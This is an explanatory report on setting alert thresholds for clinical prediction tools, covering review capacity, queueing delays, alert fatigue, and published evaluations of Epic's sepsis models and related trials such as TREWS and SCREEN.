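An alert budget can reverse the result of a net benefit calculation. Suppose staff in the 2,000-patient hospital can check only 120 alerts. At the higher threshold they can check all 117 and find 60 sick patients. At the lower threshold, if they check the 270 alerts in random order until they reach their limit, they will find about 36. The higher threshold is then better even for a hospital that would accept nine false alerts for each true one. Ordinary net benefit is calculated as if staff act on every alert. *Assessing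 the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers) gives a method for calculating it when resources are limited. A budget can also make a staffing shortage look like a property of the software. If a hospital raises the threshold because it has too few nurses, it should also count the patients it will miss as a result.

A tiered system, such as the Ochsner tool with its four risk bands, uses more than one threshold, with a stronger response at each level. In the 2,000-patient hospital, the 117 patients above the higher threshold could trigger a pop-up, and the 153 between the two thresholds could get a flag on the patient list. Staff would check the flagged patients during the next round of observations, when checking them adds little work. In the cost formula, a less disruptive response has a smaller H, which justifies acting at a lower risk. But 20 of the 153 are sick,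 and they depend on staff noticing the flag.

### Why one number does not transfer

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. For each system, they found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
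| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

If all four systems had used a threshold of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Emory would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alerts than at 37. The systems differed partly because each had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so a score of 25 was not calculated the same way at Michigan and Emory. Michigan and Oregon also had more of the complicated, long-staying patients who develop sepsis later in their stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model finds sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in the hospital.

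Prevalence affects the choice even when the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose only 10 of the 2,000 patients have the condition, and p is 0.1. At the lower threshold, the tool finds eight of them and gives 199 false alerts, for a net benefit of −0.0071. At the higher threshold, it finds six and gives about 60 false alerts, for a net benefit of −0.0003. Both are negative, so this hospital would do better with no alerts than with either threshold, although the same tool was useful when 100 patients were sick.

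A threshold can also stop working when staff or machines measure patients more often. Surgical wards have used thresholds of 3 or 4 for early warning scores that nurses calculate from vital signs. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that when researchers calculated a similar score from wearable sensors, those thresholds gave the highest false alarm rates, and alarms rose quickly as the time between calculations shortened. It suggests a threshold of 5 instead. The British NEWS2 score, also based on vital signs, has a related problem. It was developed for paper charts and stand-alone use, where ward staff often chose not to pass on an alert, but an electronic record sends every alert automatically.

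The same threshold can work differently for different patients. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones. A lower threshold for young adults would catch more of their sepsis cases and add few false alerts. Rogers and colleagues simulated separate thresholds for different types of diagnosis and estimated that this would raise the maximum savings from $4.3 billion to $4.6 billion. But they note that hospitals often don't settle a patient's diagnostic category until discharge. Age is on the record from the start, so a threshold that varies by age would be much easier to use.

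Hospitals can test a threshold before staff have to respond to its alerts by running the tool silently, as the Boston and Philadelphia hospitals did. A few months of silent scores are enough to count how many alerts each ward would have received at several thresholds, and how many sick patients each threshold would have missed. For a rare emergency, those months may include only a few cases, so the alert count will be much more reliable than the estimate of sensitivity.

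## How many alerts clinicians can review in time

A hospital can learn from a silent trial how many alerts to expect, but not whether staff could check each one before its review window closes. One nurse may easily handle twelve alerts spread over a day, but if the same twelve arrive within two hours, some patients could wait too long. The wait depends on how often alerts arrive, how long each check takes and how many people are checking.

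### Treating alerts as a queue

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA (2023) used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how long medical scans wait for a radiologist. They wanted to measure how much time patients gain when software moves suspicious scans to the front of the line. In their simplest case, one radiologist reads scans in the order they arrive. The same model can describe one clinician checking alerts.

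Let a be the average number of alerts that arrive per hour and m the average number of reviews the clinician can complete in an hour of uninterrupted work. The share of alerts whose review is still unfinished t hours after they arrive is:

Share late = exp(−(m − a)t)

Here exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x, which equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks toward zero as x grows. The formula comes from the number of alerts already waiting or under review when a new one arrives. The chance that there are n of them is (1 − a/m) × (a/m)ⁿ. The clinician has to finish those n reviews and then the new one, and the formula combines the possible times for every n, weighted by the chance of that n. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (m − a) hours, so it rises as the clinician's spare capacity, m − a, shrinks.

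The model makes several assumptions:

- One reviewer checks every alert in order of arrival and has no other work.
- Alerts arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which about 63% of reviews are shorter than average and a few are much longer.
- The reviewer can complete more reviews per hour than there are alerts. Otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

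### Two thresholds and one reviewer

Suppose the 270 alerts at the lower threshold in the 2,000-patient example arrive over 54 hours, or five an hour. Over the same period, the 117 alerts at the higher threshold arrive at 2.17 an hour. One reviewer is always on duty and must finish checking each alert within 30 minutes. The results are illustrative and do not come from a real hospital.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
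|---|---|---|
| **10 minutes per review** | | |
| Alerts finished late | 61% | 15% |
| True alerts reviewed in time | 31 of 80 | 51 of 60 |
| **5 minutes per review** | | |
| Alerts finished late | 3% | 1% |
| True alerts reviewed in time | 78 of 80 | 60 of 60 |

At 10 minutes per review, the lower threshold flags 20 more sick patients, but the reviewer reaches 20 fewer in time. The reviewer receives five alerts an hour and can review six, which leaves so little spare capacity that the average alert takes an hour to clear. At five minutes per review, the reviewer reaches more sick patients in time with the lower threshold. The two thresholds do equally well at about eight minutes, so the best threshold depends on review capacity as well as the tool's accuracy.

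The choice of threshold also depends on how much time is available for review. The earlier calculation for possible sepsis without shock left 129 minutes. If each review took 10 minutes, only 12% of reviews at the lower threshold would finish late. The reviewer would check about 71 of the 80 true alerts in time, compared with nearly all 60 at the higher threshold. A hospital could therefore justify a lower threshold for a problem that allows two hours for review than for one that allows 30 minutes, even with the same staff.

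### When alerts do not arrive steadily

Alerts tend to come in bursts. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the sepsis model's alerts were most frequent immediately after admission and then gradually declined. If eight alerts an hour arrive for three hours and the reviewer can complete six an hour, about six alerts will be waiting at the end, which is another hour's work even if no more arrive. A hospital that staffs for the daily average will be short of reviewers when new patients are arriving.

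Reviewers also have other duties. A nurse who can spend only half of each hour on alerts completes three 10-minute reviews an hour instead of six, and cannot keep up with five alerts an hour. The formula can also overestimate the wait. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the average wait before a review began at the lower threshold would fall from 50 minutes to 25, because a few very long reviews would no longer delay all the alerts behind them.

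The model also assumes that clinicians take the same care however long the queue gets. In practice, they can clear a backlog quickly by closing alerts without checking them.

### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Clinicians dismiss, or override, 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). They may not have time to read the alerts, may have learned that most are not useful, or may have stopped noticing messages they have seen many times. These explanations call for different solutions, since adding staff will not make clinicians trust unreliable alerts.

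Research on alarms in other settings has found that people respond less often when a smaller share of alarms are true. One possible reason is probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it is right. If clinicians matched exactly and couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would act on 30% of alerts at the lower threshold and reach about 24 of the 80 sick patients it flagged. At the higher threshold, they would act on 51% and reach about 31 of 60. They would therefore reach more sick patients at the higher threshold, even with unlimited time.

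Ancker and colleagues studied records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers tested whether how often clinicians accepted reminders was related to how many patients they saw, how many reminders they received per visit and how often the same reminder came up again for the same patient within a year.

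| | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |

After the researchers adjusted for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in acceptance. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% drop. The number of patient visits made no clear difference.

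This suggests that repetitive alerts matter more than a busy schedule, but it does not fully separate distrust of the alerts from lack of time. A clinician who gets six reminders in one visit has less time for each, even if they see few patients in a year. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones, and a clinician who has already decided against a vaccine for a patient has good reason to dismiss the next reminder.

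The evidence that people stop noticing familiar alerts is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and only one, for flu vaccines, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Patients who came in late in the season had probably already had the vaccine. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

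None of these outpatient reminders concerned a patient in immediate danger. Hospital studies involve situations closer to urgent alerts, but many rely on staff reports of their own behavior. British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. Sicker patients may generate more alerts and leave nurses less time to answer them, so the number of alerts may not explain the whole difference.

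*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. Some nurses ignored alarms that could have signaled deterioration, and some hospital teams turned alarms off because earlier ones had exhausted the nurses. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians complained about alerts that were irrelevant or appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a chart for another purpose. Some had given up on their system's alerts, and one said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." Low reported fatigue can therefore mean that clinicians have stopped using the alerts.

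### When dismissing an alert is correct

Clinicians can have a high override rate without ignoring useful advice. One in 25 P-WIN alerts is correct, so a nurse who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss 96% of them. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that many overrides are appropriate because clinicians have information about the patient that the software does not have in a usable form.

Suppose two nurses each receive the 270 alerts at the lower threshold and dismiss 190 of them, or 70%. One checks every alert and acts on all 80 true ones. The other dismisses alerts at random and, on average, misses 56 sick patients. Because their override rates are identical, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed to tell the two nurses apart.

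Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to judge which overrides of drug interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts the clinician received at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from excess alerts than a high override rate alone is.

An override rate can fall even if clinicians handle the remaining alerts no differently. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. If pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing how they handled any of them. Removing the alerts would still save them time, but the lower rate would not show that they had started paying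 more attention.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Removing a modest number of alerts can shorten the queue considerably. About a quarter of the reminders in Ancker's study were repeats. If a hospital reviewer received five alerts an hour and the same share were repeats, silencing them would reduce the rate to 3.75 an hour. At 10 minutes per review, the share finished late would fall from 61% to 32%.

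Silencing can also hide a patient's deterioration, as Tuttle and colleagues' results suggested, and it doesn't make an inaccurate tool more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low. A hospital could let a new alert through during the pause if the patient's score rose sharply, although this would bring back some of the false alerts.

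*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* estimates that P-WIN, with hourly predictions and a 12-hour silencing period after each alert, would produce about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit while catching 80% of emergencies. By the queue formula, one reviewer spending 10 minutes on each alert would finish 8% of them after the 30-minute limit.

The paper proposes using the alerts to call bedside team huddles. If each huddle took 30 minutes and one team attended them all, 56% of alerts would miss the 30-minute limit. But the alerts came a median of about ten hours before the emergency, and only about 1% would take more than four hours to clear. A team could therefore manage ten alerts a shift, even with long reviews, if it does not treat every alert as an immediate emergency.

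A more accurate model can reduce alerts without a longer pause between alerts. When researchers set P-WIN to catch the same share of emergencies as the hospital's older rule-based tool, it produced 0.03 alerts per patient-day, compared with 0.10 for the older tool. For 100 patients, that is three alerts a day instead of ten. The difference was much smaller when counted by admission, with the older tool requiring 1.6 times as many evaluations for each child who had an emergency.

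The 2026 review of decision support also describes software that learns which alerts each prescriber tends to dismiss and suppresses them. According to the review, this has worked only in single-site studies. Such software could learn to hide correct alerts that a clinician wrongly dismisses. Requiring a reason for each override might discourage careless dismissals, but it would make every false alert take longer to dismiss.

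### Checking the highest-risk patients first

Ranking alerts by risk lets the reviewer reach the patients most likely to be sick without turning off alerts for everyone else. Suppose the hospital keeps the lower threshold, but the reviewer always checks patients above the higher threshold first, interrupting another review if necessary. At 10 minutes per review, the reviewer would reach 51 of the 60 sick patients in the high-scoring group within 30 minutes, the same number as if there were no other alerts. The reviewer would also reach about 6 of the 20 sick patients with lower scores in that time.

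That makes 57 patients in all, compared with 31 when the reviewer works in order of arrival. But the average time to clear a lower-scoring alert would rise from 60 minutes to 94. Some sick patients would wait longer because their scores were only moderately high.

Ranking helps most when the queue is long. Thompson and colleagues found that software for prioritizing scans saves more time in a busy, short-staffed department. At five minutes per review, the reviewer in the example reaches 78 of the 80 true alerts in time without ranking, so ranking could add at most two more.

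Patients the software does not flag can also face delays. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a radiology department that uses several AI tools at once. Because flagged scans move ahead, patients may wait longer if the software misses their condition or if they have an urgent condition that none of the tools is designed to detect. A hospital that measures waiting times only for the condition its tool detects will miss these delays.

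Tiered alerts, such as the amber and red ones in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, are a simpler form of ranking. Staff can quickly see which patients to check first, but a patient just below the red threshold may wait much longer than one just above it, even though their risks are almost the same. A hospital can limit that wait by setting a maximum for amber alerts, but staff then have less freedom to prioritize red ones.

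### Adding reviewers

A second reviewer greatly reduces delays at the lower threshold, especially if both work from a shared list. If each reviewer covers half the wards, one may have a backlog while the other has nothing to check. The table compares these arrangements at five alerts an hour and 10 minutes per review.

| Arrangement | True alerts reviewed within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, order of arrival | 31 of 80 |
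| One reviewer, high scores first | 57 of 80 |
| Two reviewers, each covering half the wards | 66 of 80 |
| Two reviewers sharing one list | 74 of 80 |

Two reviewers would again find more sick patients in time with the lower threshold than with the higher one, where they would reach about 57 of the 60. This requires a second salary, and each reviewer would spend less than half their time on alerts. The idle time lets them respond quickly, though a manager might see it as waste and give them other work. Nurses who review alerts remotely can share one list across several hospitals, although they cannot examine the patient.

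### Net benefit when staff are limited

The net benefit formula described earlier assumes that staff can act on every alert. Singh and colleagues use the term "realized net benefit" for the benefit that remains when staff cannot. In one of their examples, a model flags high-risk patients for intensive care, but the unit has only three free beds. If the model correctly flags a fourth patient, that patient gains nothing. The hospital could recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Because converting beds also has drawbacks, the researchers applied a larger penalty when a converted bed went to a patient who did not need it.

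The same idea applies when reviewers are short of time. In the next table, a true alert counts only if the reviewer finishes checking it within 30 minutes, but every false alert still counts as a harm. The break-even risk, p, is 0.1.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited staff | 0.0294 | 0.0268 |
| One reviewer, 5 minutes per review | 0.0282 | 0.0266 |
| One reviewer, 10 minutes per review | 0.0052 | 0.0224 |

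Slow reviews remove most of the lower threshold's benefit but only a small part of the higher threshold's. If p is 0.2 instead, the higher threshold is better at both review speeds because the lower threshold's extra false alerts are weighted more heavily. Adding staff would therefore not justify the lower threshold in every hospital.

*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the team agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores every patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day. If staff will accept no more than two, the alert rate cannot exceed about 1.7%. A budget like this limits the average workload, but two alerts at the same moment may still be too many for a nurse working alone.

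A strict limit on alerts can make a model miss many of the patients who die. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts death within 30 days using data from the first six hours of intensive care. In one set of records, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients to catch 90% of the deaths. When limited to ten of every 100, it caught 52% of the deaths, although more than half of the patients it flagged died. In another set, it caught 34% under the same limit.

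*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes teams that give clinicians a table of alert counts, positive predictive value and sensitivity at several thresholds. If the table also included the share of alerts that staff would review late, clinicians could see whether staff could work fast enough to achieve the listed sensitivity.

### Testing thresholds against staff capacity

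In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem using records from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In their simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift. If there is enough time, the assistant checks 60% of flagged patients for sepsis, and 10% of the others, for example because another clinician has asked. Otherwise, the simulation randomly selects which of these patients are checked.

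Suppose the software flags the 40 patients with the highest scores. The assistant then has 24 flagged patients and 16 others to check. If the assistant has time for 60 checks, a third of that time goes unused, and the hospital should flag more patients. If the assistant has time for only 20, some checks go to flagged patients with moderate scores instead of those with the highest scores, so the hospital should flag fewer.

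With fixed thresholds that flagged 20% or 40% of patients, clinicians reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases during the shift than with the best threshold for the available staff. A hospital with a 40% shortfall would need about 67% more review capacity to close it. Even when the assistant prioritized high scores, clinicians using the fixed thresholds at low capacity still missed up to half of the cases they would have reached with the best threshold.

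The best model also depended on staffing. Epic's sepsis model had a higher area under the curve (0.826) than a model the researchers built (0.806). But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13% more sepsis cases on average, because more of its highest-scoring patients were sick. Overall accuracy still matters. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* found that, for hospital readmissions, a model with an area of 0.85 made much better use of limited staff than one with an area of 0.73.

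Chan and colleagues based the 10% and 60% response rates on advice from a clinician at the hospital system, not on measurements of staff behavior. They also kept the 60% rate constant regardless of how many false alerts the software produced. If physician assistants respond less often as false alerts increase, a threshold that flags 40% of patients would do even worse than the simulation suggests.

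## Sepsis alerts

Epic's sepsis model is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to Dutta and colleagues. It is also one of the models in Chan and colleagues' staffing simulation. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals running the current version, and more than 100 organizations still using the original. Researchers have tested both versions on large numbers of patients, and the results show how much a more accurate model reduces the work of checking alerts.

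### What a sepsis model calculates

The current version of Epic's sepsis model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments, procedures and medicines. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability.

The original version, released in 2018, used logistic regression. It multiplied each input by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the total into a score. Version 2, released in November 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. This method can account for combinations of inputs. For example, a fast pulse can matter more when the patient also has a fever. Hospitals can also retrain version 2 on data from their own past patients.

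To train a model, developers have to label each past patient as septic or not. Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so developers apply a rule to the records. Epic trains version 2 of its model on a definition called Sepsis-3. A patient meets it if doctors order a culture (a sample tested for bacteria) and give antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsens at around the same time by at least two points on a standard scale. Doctors' decisions therefore help determine who counts as septic. If nobody cultures or treats an infected patient, developers will label that patient as not septic, and an alert about the patient will count as false.

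### The original model in Michigan and Houston

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. It flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research, calls the model "63% effective," which confuses the area under the curve with the sensitivity of 33%.

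Epic had reported better results, but with a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Billing codes record what a hospital charged for and don't reliably show when sepsis began.

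Epic also answered that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before relying on it. With the original version, a hospital could choose the alert threshold but not change the model's weights. Michigan had already chosen a threshold of 6, from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the area under the curve.

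The original model did little better in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) covered 145,885 visits in 2023. The alert fired in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 (31%) of those patients had sepsis. With a six-hour window, the PPV fell to 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%. The median lead time before the onset of sepsis was 0 minutes, so about half of the alerts for septic patients came too late to give any warning.

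### How treatment data leak into the prediction

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 1 p.m. and orders a blood culture and an antibiotic. Such orders are common among septic patients, so the model's next score rises and triggers an alert. At 2 p.m. a laboratory result meets the last criterion in the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who measures from 2 p.m. will count the alert as an early warning, although the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict. The original Epic model was especially prone to it because its inputs included antibiotics.

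*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined sepsis predictions in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers then removed later prediction scores from the analysis in stages.

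| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, so it doesn't measure prediction. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. Among patients doctors did not yet suspect of having sepsis, 19 of every 20 alerts would have been false.

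Leakage probably does not explain the whole decline, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. The median number of clinical orders was 22 when doctors first acted and 79 when patients met the definition. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its area fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Less data could therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's drop.

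The method may also have made both models look less accurate than they were. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave them more time to reach a high score, while half of the septic patients met the definition within five hours. Do and colleagues found that such differences in length lowered their model's area under the curve.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2 is clearly more accurate. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same 227,091 encounters. The area under the curve was between 0.65 and 0.84 for the original, depending on the health system, and between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV per encounter rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. (It is much lower when researchers judge each prediction separately, as Tuttle and colleagues did.)

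The table gives results for version 2 at those thresholds. The number of patients flagged per day is an estimate based on the sensitivity, the specificity and the length of each study period. It counts only each patient's first alert, and the Emory figure covers six hospitals.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
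| Area before clinicians first acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Patients flagged per day | About 50 | About 10 | About 70 | About 14 |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Septic patients without a usable score before onset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row is the most encouraging because using only the scores from before clinicians recognized the sepsis barely reduced the model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues found a sharp drop with the original model. Wong and colleagues counted an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as a sign of recognition.

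An alert can come too early to be useful. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Researchers who judge whole encounters count such an alert as correct, but a doctor who examined the patient when it came would probably have found nothing to treat.

The last row shows a limitation that the sensitivity figure does not reflect. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who became septic during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left 70% of septic patients. The 60% sensitivity applies only to that group, so the model flagged only about 42% of all septic patients in time. Many of the excluded patients were presumably ill enough on arrival for staff to notice without software.

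The workload also depends on the time window used to count sepsis cases. Staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would start within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one that would start at any time during the stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer window suits actions such as adding the patient to a watchlist.

These results give some support to Epic's case for local tuning, but they can't show how much tuning helped, because all four systems had tuned version 2, which also used a different kind of model from the original. Even after tuning, Michigan had a PPV of only 13%.

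### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research. SEP-1 comes from Medicare's quality rules and requires both organ dysfunction and signs of whole-body inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The table gives PPVs and lead times from the researchers' analysis of alert thresholds.

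| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Area under the curve | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

For the same software and patients, a vendor could advertise an area under the curve of 0.94 and a critic could cite 0.85, depending on the definition of sepsis each used. SEP-1 gives the largest area but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition. PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold under any definition.

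The definition also affects whether researchers can detect leakage. Dutta and colleagues reported no significant loss of accuracy when they used only predictions from before clinicians had recognized sepsis. But under Sepsis-3 they had set the onset at the culture or antibiotic order, and the main analysis already stopped there, so excluding predictions made after those orders would remove very little. The lactate test was a better cutoff because doctors could order it earlier, and with that cutoff the area under the curve fell to 0.75.

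Wong and colleagues also tested the model on scores from before the lactate order and found almost no decline in performance, with areas under the curve between 0.81 and 0.90. Differences in method or in how doctors at each hospital use the test might explain the disagreement. A hospital cannot assume from either study that its own version would find patients before doctors suspect sepsis.

### What happened when clinicians received the alerts

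Even an accurate sepsis alert helps a patient only if staff act on it. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the original Epic model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

Clinicians responded to TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, far more often. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated nearly nine in ten of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 38% is not directly comparable with the PPVs for Epic's model, because the clinicians used their own judgment just after reading an alert that suggested sepsis, while researchers testing Epic's model applied a fixed definition to the records.

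Septic patients had 18.7% lower mortality when a clinician confirmed their TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The research was a cohort study, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes it as a trial. The researchers did not assign patients to prompt or late responses, and the care teams that responded late may have been overwhelmed.

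Differences between busy and quiet wards could produce much of this gap even if answering the alert had no effect. Suppose 100 flagged patients are on quiet wards, where 10% die and staff answer 80% of alerts promptly. Another 100 are on busy wards, where 15% die and staff answer 40% promptly. Among the 120 patients with prompt answers, 14 die, or 11.7%. Among the other 80, 11 die, or 13.8%. Mortality is 15% lower with a prompt answer, although the timing of the answer had no effect on deaths in this example. The TREWS researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, but records rarely show how busy a team was. The comparison could also understate the benefit of a prompt answer if staff answered fastest for the sickest patients.

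The comparison also leaves out hospitals without TREWS. All the patients had an alert, so the result concerns how quickly staff responded. Some staff who responded promptly may have already suspected sepsis.

#### Before-and-after studies

The evidence for COMPOSER, a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego, comes from comparing patients before and after hospitals turned it on. Its developers reported better survival afterward, but other changes over the same period, such as new staff or a sepsis training program, could have contributed to the improvement.

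Alerts can also change which patients count as septic. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die. The hospital then turns on an alert, and doctors diagnose sepsis in 25 more patients with milder illness, one of whom dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 16.8% even though the alert saved no one. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study of the original Epic model by Cull and colleagues, which found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis. That study also identified its patients from billing codes.

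#### Randomized trials

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of tools for emergency care, describes a cluster-randomized trial at one hospital in Thailand. With a machine learning alert, 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed from 8.3 percentage points to 5.5. Because the trial was randomized, it is much better evidence than the TREWS comparison that an alert speeds up treatment, although the effect may differ at other hospitals.

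The SCREEN trial, printed in *JAMA* in 2025, is much larger and measured deaths. It took place at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alerts used a simple rule instead of machine learning, firing if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the intervention and wards then adopt it in random order. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* divided 45 wards into nine groups, and one group switched on the alerts every two months. Until then, the software recorded alerts without showing them to staff.

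Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of other patients, according to Critical Care Reviews. But after adjustment for time period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. The headline *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) refers to the adjusted result.

Both results can be true because the wards with alerts had more of their patients late in the trial, during the pandemic. Suppose each group has 10,000 patients. In the group without alerts, 9,000 come early, when 3% die, and 1,000 come late, when 4% die. In the group with alerts, 1,000 come early, when 2.6% die, and 9,000 come late, when 3.4% die. The alerts lower mortality in both periods, yet 332 patients die with alerts and 310 without. In SCREEN, 11.8% of the patients on wards with alerts had COVID-19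 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others.

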